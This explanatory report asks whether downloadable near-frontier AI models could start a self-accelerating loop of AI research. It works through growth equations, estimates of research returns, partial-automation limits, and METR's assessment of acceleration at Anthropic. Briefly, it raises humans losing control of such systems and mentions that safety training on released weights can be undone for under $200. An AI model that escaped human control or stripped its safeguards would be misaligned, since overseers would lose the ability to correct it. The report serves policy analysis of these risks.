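# Can publicly available near-frontier AI models start a self-accelerating loop of AI research?

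## What the question asks and why the answer matters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research, and the cycle accelerates until AI capability grows much faster than it did while humans led the work. Most discussion of it concerns a few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable models and keep them on their own servers. But anyone can download models that are some months behind the best of these. A UK government institute estimates that the lag in cyber capabilities is four to seven months (reported by Semafor in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Could someone use one of these public models to start an intelligence explosion, or would that take a model stronger than any that exists today?

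The answer affects how much a pause in AI development would achieve. Anthropic wrote in its essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were signalling a slower pace, according to *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The frontier here means the most capable models in existence, including unreleased ones that laboratories use internally. A pause would stop the frontier from advancing, but it would not affect model weights that people have already downloaded. If those weights are enough to start a self-accelerating loop, a pause would come too late to prevent one; otherwise, it might delay one for as long as the pause lasts.

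The stakes are large on most accounts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, that humans could lose control of the systems, and that whoever held them could escape the ordinary checks on power. It also predicts that an explosion would bring benefits such as medical cures years or decades sooner. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

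### What a release hands over

A language model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text. The weights hold much of what the model has learned. An open-weight model, or public model, is one whose developer has posted its weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

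In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts what comes next in a huge amount of text and other data, and the algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. At the frontier, a training run can last three months or more, on hardware that few organisations own. Post-training then adjusts the same weights. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers can spend a great deal on post-training, but small amounts of it can be very cheap. Running the model, which engineers call inference, ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged. The computer uses them to calculate an output from an input.

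Most serious uses also involve a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats a model as an agent only when a harness runs it in a loop with tools and memory. The owner of a model can therefore get more out of it without changing its weights, by rewriting the harness or running more copies for longer.

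Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do all of this except, in practice, pretrain a model that rivals those at the frontier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing power to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

A developer cannot take back weights it has released. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse a customer, patch a flaw or switch the model off, but once other people have copies of the weights, deleting the original file does not affect those copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the risks cross borders along with the weights and that the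 safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

An outsider who has a model's weights but not its training data and code cannot reproduce the training from the beginning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges this limit while making a substantial case for openness. Outsiders can audit a public model for flaws, study its internal workings (which access through a company's interface does not allow) and build on it without the money to train their own. The last benefit is also the source of the worry, because a research loop would consist of building on existing systems.

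### From Good's machine to research agents

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described this kind of loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good guessed that it would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry".

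Most criticism of Good's claim since then has focused on the word "unquestionably". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reframed the claim as a question about how much further improvement an AI gets from using its abilities to improve those same abilities. He illustrated it with the first man-made critical nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, which depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While k was below 1, pulling out a control rod made the neutron count climb and then level off. At k = 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the pile down. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and AI research may well not behave like uranium, but the example shows how a process can respond strongly to each push without becoming self-sustaining.

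Parts of Good's loop, which nobody could build for decades, are now ordinary engineering, as Chen and colleagues describe. Models criticise and revise their own outputs, train on data they have generated, rewrite their own harnesses, and search for algorithms that are then used in the infrastructure of AI development. By Anthropic's account of its own work, people wrote all the code from 2021 to 2023, engineers then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning venue. Even so, nearly all the work Chen and colleagues survey concerns improvement against a fixed external measure, usually with a human auditing the results.

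### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI is now "improving itself" may mean that AI helps researchers, that it replaces most research labour, or that AI research sustains its own acceleration. Evidence that AI helps researchers is often mistaken for evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

Few people at the leading AI companies dispute that AI helps researchers. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, which models can now handle. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, but notes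 that some observers consider it no more significant than a better programming language.

Replacing most research labour is much harder, because researchers also have to decide what to try, notice when a result is wrong and choose how to use their computing power. AI can therefore write a large share of the code without doing an equal share of the work. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous. The researcher now works twice as fast, and further improvements in coding cannot increase that speed. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, with human review of code becoming the new bottleneck. A more relevant measure is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that share rose steeply from 1% to 26%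 between March and August 2026, but remained well short of most of the work.

Self-sustained acceleration depends on the whole system, including its computing power and the difficulty of the remaining problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two researchers at the evaluation organisation METR and seven other economists, gives the most useful definition. AI systems must be enough to speed up progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", such as human labour and training compute. A laboratory could therefore replace every researcher and still fail this test, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the AI workforce expands. Toner and colleagues call this outcome a "fizzle". A laboratory could also pass with humans still on the staff, provided that progress kept accelerating without more of them.

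The automation threshold is the level of AI research ability at which the loop accelerates with little further human labour. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. The threshold need not be a single test score. If computing power limits the loop, a model that falls short on one company's hardware might suffice on ten times as much.

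### The argument for restraint, in steps

Frontier-training restraint is a voluntary or agreed limit on training models more capable, or with more computing power, than those that exist. The argument that such a limit could prevent an explosion, with capable weights already public, goes like this:

1. Public models lie below the automation threshold.
2. Nothing their holders can do without frontier training lifts them over it.
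3. The restraint binds everyone able to train past the limit.

Therefore the explosion does not start.

The argument for restraint is incomplete because its premises cover public models and future models, but not the models that laboratories already hold in private. If one of those is above the threshold, or would be with a better harness, its owner could start the loop without training a new model. A defender of restraint has to show that these models fall short too, or extend the limit to what laboratories may do with them.

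Researchers can partly test whether public models lie below the threshold by giving them AI research tasks and comparing the results with those of skilled humans and frontier models. Measurements of how far public models lag behind the frontier, such as those Epoch AI collects under *Open-weight models*, also help. The laboratories provide indirect evidence. If stronger models with far more computing power have not set off self-sustained acceleration there, weaker models with less presumably have not either. But this inference relies on outsiders' knowledge of what happens inside the companies, which Toner and colleagues describe as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosure. The inference may also stop holding over time. If a pause capped models at today's frontier, public developers could still catch up with it, so a long pause would work only if that frontier were itself below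 the threshold. If public models are already above the threshold, restraint cannot prevent the loop from starting. It could still keep the best-equipped companies from adding stronger models to the process, but prevention would then depend on controlling computing power.

Experiments can test the claim that holders cannot lift a public model over the threshold. An experiment would apply post-training, a better harness and more running time to a released model, measure how much its research ability rises, and then estimate how much computing power a loop built on it would need. The wording of the limit also matters. If it forbids greater capability, anyone who post-trains a public model past the frontier has broken it, and the problem is enforcement. A limit that forbids only larger training runs would leave a cheap route past the frontier legal.

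A commenter on the online essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…* supported this worry with the example of DeepScaleR, a tiny model that became competitive with frontier models in high-school mathematics after a $4,500 fine-tune. The commenter reasoned that governments can find a giant data centre but could hardly find a $4,500 training run. High-school mathematics is a narrow skill with checkable answers, so the example shows that cheap post-training can produce large gains in at least one area, but not that it can produce a model capable of AI research. If it can, restraint on large training runs would delay such a model only until somebody works out how to train it cheaply, and nobody knows how long that would take.

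Whether a restraint binds everyone who matters is a political and institutional question. The answer depends on who owns enough chips to train past the limit, who has agreed not to, and whether anyone could detect a violation. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos, and expects that a pause by one laboratory alone would change who leads but little else. If a capable developer does not join, the delay lasts roughly until that developer catches up and passes the limit. The restraint could then also do harm by giving the lead to the least cautious developers.

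If the premise is false, restraint does not rule out an explosion, but one still might not start. If AI research gets harder faster than AI labour grows, the loop dies away regardless of who runs it or how strong the model is. Restraint would then not have been needed to prevent an explosion, though it might have served other purposes.

### Where people stand

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that an explosion is possible because feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are sceptical. Qu Ao, a researcher whom 凤凰网 interviewed, says that only partial loops run today. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*,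 interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more doubtful of explosive growth than those at frontier laboratories. Toner and colleagues suspect that new data may not settle the question in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence.

Opinion is split differently on whether model weights should be public. Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones. A US government review concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers based on demonstrated safety.

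The essay that drew the comment about cheap fine-tuning argues that forecasters cannot leave public models out of their accounts of an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that a model a year behind the frontier during an explosion would be irrelevant. He was assuming that frontier models would keep improving rapidly. If a restraint on frontier development worked, they would stop improving, and public models would have time to catch up.

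## When AI research by AI speeds itself up

Kokotajlo's argument starts with an intelligence explosion already under way. An explosion begins if the supply of AI research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, because progress then speeds up; otherwise, progress dies away.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both outcomes with a toy example in their Forethought report of March 2025. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the number of papers needed instead grows by only half each time, from 2 to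 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and in the example's arithmetic infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The tipping point is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, because every doubling of efficiency then takes two months.

### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation that dates from 1995. Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do. Let R stand for research input, the total effective effort of people and AI systems. Leaving out a constant that depends only on the units, the equation is:

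growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort makes software grow twice as fast. The real value is probably lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about half. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, once software has doubled, the same effort makes it grow only about 71% as fast as before.

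The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. To see what r means, suppose that people do the research and software improves at a steady pace. Their effort must keep growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, and the equation balances when software grows r times as fast as research input. So r is the number of times software doubles each time research input doubles, which historical data can help to estimate. (In steady growth, cumulative input doubles as often as current input, so either will do as the measure.)

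Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets those chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A, and A can take its place in the equation:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is larger than 1, the growth rate rises as software improves.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. The exponent in the last equation is 0.1, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. After ten doublings, the growth rate is twice its original value. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and the exponent is −0.15. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by about 0.90, and after ten it is roughly a third of its original value.

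Early on, the two cases would be hard to tell apart. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about five and a half months when r is 1.2 and a little under seven when r is 0.8. In the accelerating case, the equation reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call this growth hyperbolic because the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. They point out that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. The equation is therefore useful for judging whether progress is accelerating at a given moment, but it is a poor way to predict where that progress ends.

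Higher values of r would give very different results. In a Forethought example with λ = 1 and r = 3, software takes one month to double when AI takes over the research. The next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and about 8 days. But a loop that dies away can also be fast at first. With the same start and r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from better software and more hardware combined. So if new hardware were frozen just as AI became able to do all the research, progress might continue at about its usual pace for a year, even if no explosion was possible.

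### Estimates of r and objections to them

The best-documented estimate that Forethought uses comes from computer vision, not from language models. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of people publishing in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles called satisfiability problems. Most of these kinds of software are only loosely related to modern AI.

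Forethought then adjusts the vision estimate by judgement. Better post-training and harnesses add to the gains from better pretraining, and might double r. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. That gives a best guess for r of 1 to 4. But all historical progress took place while computing power was growing quickly, and some of it may have depended on that growth. For a loop on fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its range to 0.5 to 2, and puts the probability of a software-driven explosion after full automation at 30% to 60%.

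Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and get a value in the middle of that range. They take both software efficiency and research input to have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. The published estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all software improvements together. With the same growth in research input, those estimates would make r about 0.4 and 2.1. The data are therefore consistent with both a strongly accelerating loop and one that soon dies away.

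Forethought acknowledges that counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. If the average researcher became more productive over the period, or if companies did more unpublished work, research effort grew faster than the number of authors, and r is lower than estimated. The estimate could also be too low.

Most of the estimates measure the cost of training a model, but the loop depends on the cost of running one. Some improvements reduce training costs much more than running costs. If a new method achieves the same performance with a model half the size, running the model costs half as much, but training it costs a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less data. If all progress were of this kind, research input would rise only with the square root of training efficiency, and r would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. Forethought replies that in image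 recognition the two kinds of efficiency improved at nearly the same pace, doubling every 15 to 16 months. It adds that cheaper training lets developers build larger and more capable models. Both points are reasonable, but the first is based on one field over a few years.

Training time can also limit the acceleration, because more researchers will not help much if each generation of AI takes months to train. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and every later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the total is 20 months. This works only while r is high enough, since efficiency gains used to shorten runs are not available for better models. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could allow runs that are three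 times shorter and models that use ten times as much effective computing power. Forethought estimates that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI up to three times as long.

Finally, r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought argues that this limit is probably far away. By its rough calculation, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If that comparison is fair, AI training could become a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. But the room for improvement is weak evidence about r, which measures how hard the improvements are to find.

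### When AI does only part of the work

So far AI has done all the research. Suppose instead that it speeds up only a share f of the work, by a factor of s. A project that used to take one year now takes (1−f) + f/s years, so the pace of research rises by a factor of:

1 / ((1−f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law in general form. Even if AI does its share instantly, the pace cannot rise by more than 1/(1−f).

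| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 3 times faster | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does half the research work ten times faster, the other half takes up 91% of the total time. Extending AI to more of the work then speeds up research much more than making it even faster at the same half. Going from 90% automation to 99% raises the maximum overall speedup tenfold, while going from no automation to 50% only doubles it. The pace of research may therefore rise only modestly for a long time, and then steeply once AI takes over the last few tasks.

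The formula holds only if people can move to the work that remains. Suppose half of a team writes code and the other half designs experiments. If AI makes coding instantaneous, the programmers have nothing to do, but the designers are as busy as before, so the team produces no more than it did. The pace doubles only if the programmers can also design experiments. Forethought expects researchers to move in this way, so that when AI can do 95% of the tasks, the remaining 5% receive 20 times as much human effort as they do today. This fairly describes a large laboratory of versatile people, but it is less convincing if the remaining 5% consists of choosing research directions, which few people do well. Extra people do not help at all if the team is waiting for a training run to finish.

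The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every task as indispensable. A laboratory might make up for mediocre experimental design by running many more experiments. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses a more flexible model, where AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. The formula above corresponds to the strongest possible bottlenecks. With a moderate setting (a value of −1 for the bottleneck parameter in Jones's equation), the upper limit rises from 2 to 4 for 50% automation and from 10 to 100 for 90%. Nobody knows which setting suits AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear how the contributions of people and AI systems combine, because little is known about how the two differ or how much extra intelligence helps.

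Partial automation also changes the condition for acceleration. The rule that r must exceed 1 applies when research input R rises in proportion to software A. In general, acceleration requires that r times the percentage rise in R from a 1% rise in A exceed 1. If f = 0.9, r = 1.2, and AI starts at human speed and becomes faster in proportion to A, growth accelerates at first. The acceleration ends by the time AI is 1.8 times as fast as people, because the human tenth of the work then takes up too much of the total time. With r = 3, it would continue until AI was 18 times as fast.

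Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and expect AI progress to include some. In one of their examples, AI improves the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already achieves 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency, however quickly it finds the improvements.

A spurt can continue if AI keeps taking over more of the work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Its simulation also includes a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when software research is fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. That result does not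 apply to a loop running on a fixed stock of chips, but it shows why a condition based on software alone may be too strict for a developer with growing revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the general condition to the present mixture of people and AI. With r set to 1, they calculate that research productivity would have to rise by 15% for every extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They roughly estimate that productivity has risen by 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which they consider too high because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. On these numbers, each gain in software produces less than 60% of what the loop would need to sustain itself. Two of the economists describe the calibration as very loose in a note for METR, and the paper stresses that the figure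 has probably been rising. Because the 9% is an average over a year and a half, the current figure could already be closer to 15%.

### The Recursive Criticality model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does not start from full automation. The model covers a whole research organisation, with its people, and follows what happens to one small improvement in its AI. As with the neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor example, the gains build up from one development cycle to the next only if each improvement leads to a further one larger than itself. The model has four main quantities:

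- Recursive gain (a) is the increase in the productivity of later research that a small rise in AI research ability would cause if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure (χ, chi) is the fraction of that increase that gets through review, testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- Frontier hardness (σ, sigma) is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult as capability advances.
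- Delay (τ, tau) is the time between an improvement and its return as greater research ability.

Gains build up when χ × a / σ is greater than 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, which makes this condition easy to compare with the growth equation. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware and every gain reaches the next system, then χ is 1, a equals λ, and σ equals β. The condition then becomes λ/β > 1, which is the same as the condition on r.

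The two differ when the organisation fails to realise some of the potential gains. In the earlier case with r = 1.2, if it realises only 80% of the potential gain, because reviewers reject good changes or because it cannot test them all, the result is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.96. The loop then no longer sustains itself, even though neither the AI nor the difficulty of the research has changed. Closure depends on management as well as on the model, so an organisation can also have high closure while people still do much of the work, provided that they check and adopt AI contributions efficiently.

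The condition also applies only to the present, because hardness can rise as a line of research runs out. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the loop stops sustaining itself long before AI reaches general human competence, though the capability gained remains. A new architecture or training method could open up easier problems and make the loop self-sustaining again.

The delay doesn't affect whether the condition holds, but it limits the speed. However much research an organisation does, a small gain can be multiplied by at most χa/σ per cycle. At that limit, if χa/σ is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the gain takes almost two years to double. In the simplest version of the model, spending more on research brings the organisation closer to the limit but doesn't change whether the condition holds. In practice, more computing power could also raise closure, for example by allowing more tests.

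All of Burtsev's scenarios use illustrative numbers, because nobody has yet measured recursive gain, closure or hardness separately. In these scenarios, the transition from human-level to superhuman AI takes anywhere from six months to 53 years. This range shows how sensitive the outcome is to the strength of the feedback, but the scenarios' timelines are no basis for a forecast.

For public models, the most important result is that groups sharing their improvements may sustain a loop together even if none could alone. If two research groups each get back 0.7 of every gain through their own work and another 0.4 of every gain the other makes, neither reaches the threshold of 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1 because each improvement helps both. In Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of three groups that are individually below 1 moves from human-level to superhuman AI in 2.8 years, compared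 with 6.1 years for closed laboratories that share little, although the open network puts in less effort. The comparison depends on the assumed amount of sharing, and a real group would have to find, test and adopt what the others publish. Even so, tests of individual users cannot settle whether public models are below the threshold, because the users might cross it collectively.

### What kind of threshold this is

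In these models, acceleration begins at a sharp threshold, but reaching it depends on the whole research system. A better AI model can push the system past the threshold by doing more of the work or by making each gain more useful. So can better testing, more skilled staff for the tasks left to people, or a new line of research with easy discoveries ahead.

The automation threshold is therefore a range of model ability. It runs from models that are good enough only for a well-equipped organisation with people who can do what the model cannot, to models that can do everything themselves. The range may be narrow if models master the last few research tasks at about the same time, since most of the gain from automation comes with those tasks. It could be wide if one of those tasks turns out to be much harder than the rest. If r is below 1 even with full automation, there is no threshold on fixed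 hardware, though a strong model could still produce a burst of rapid progress.

Observers might not notice when the loop becomes self-sustaining. In the two worked cases, the growth rate changed by 7% or 10% with each doubling of software, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. Burtsev likewise argues that a loop that has only just begun to sustain itself looks like ordinary progress, and that heavy spending can produce fast progress without such a loop. A restraint designed to take effect when acceleration becomes obvious could therefore come late.

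A weaker model could in principle run the same loop more slowly. It would do less research on the same chips, but its next improvements would be easier to find, and other developers have already found some of them. These effects nearly cancel out in the growth equation. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, starting from software that gets a quarter as much research out of each chip reduces the initial growth rate by only 13%. Older estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a fourfold deficit corresponds to five to nine points on Epoch AI's index. A shortage of chips would slow the loop much more. With a hundredth of the chips, the loop would run about 16 times more slowly, and the explosion that took seven and a half years in the earlier example would take more than a century.

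This reasoning applies only if the weaker model can do every research task given enough computation. Forethought allows that the first automated researchers may need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Such a system would be slow and expensive, but efficiency gains could speed it up. If the model cannot do some task however long it runs, people have to do it, and the limit of 1/(1−f) applies again. Tests of public models therefore need to distinguish research tasks that the models do slowly from those they cannot do at all.

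## How much AI research the leading laboratories' models now do

The leading laboratories' strongest models are the most likely to have reached the automation threshold. Researchers there use them before release and with more computing power than almost any outsider could afford. How much research those researchers still do themselves is therefore indirect evidence about what weaker public models can do.

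### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from the evaluation organisation METR. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

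METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public measurement behind the estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The last year therefore brought roughly as much progress as the two before it. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other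 developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Anyone who looked only at released models could have missed the change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump in spring 2026, when the first Mythos model appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

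METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question. The index scores are the strongest public evidence, but they come from tasks with clear answers. Progress may have been slower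 in work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research direction.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Doubling AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI capability improves through more training compute and better software. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to supply all the extra progress. To double the overall rate of progress, software must improve three times as fast if it used to supply half the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for the uncertainty about AI's share.

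Better software in turn comes from researchers' labour and from experiment compute, the computing power spent on testing ideas. If the two matter equally and their contributions multiply, as in the standard economic model, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the pace then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour must keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates the present boost at perhaps tenfold. That would be like each researcher getting ten days of work done every day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in one another's way.

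Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity boost of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the result of her calculation. The agreement is weak support, since people judge their own productivity badly and the result depends heavily on the weight given to labour in the second step. With a weight of 0.7 instead of Cotra's 0.5, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.25 times.

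Even a large boost does not show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic's computing power was also growing, and we cannot tell from METR's estimate what would have happened with a fixed stock of chips. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much extra research each gain in capability produces, which Cunningham and colleagues had estimated to be well below the self-sustaining level. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that each point on Epoch AI's index must recently have been adding more research than before. That would bring the loop closer to sustaining itself, but nobody has published an updated comparison with the self-sustaining level. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

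### Anthropic's threshold and its verdicts

Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes two ways a model can meet it. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to the automation of research. According to Cotra's summary of the version of the policy that took effect in July, this second condition is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

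Substitution is roughly the same as the automation threshold, at least for a company with Anthropic's resources. Acceleration is a much lower threshold, which a laboratory could reach while people still directed all the work.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 met neither condition. Its staff had used the model extensively before release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Mythos 5 was above the capability index's long-term trend by about as much as its predecessor had been in April, which Anthropic took as a sign that progress was not accelerating further. Unpublished internal measures also showed no sustained doubling due to AI. Automated tests played little part in the decision because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. The decision therefore depended mostly on the experience of Anthropic's staff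 and on data that outsiders could not see.

METR had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests.

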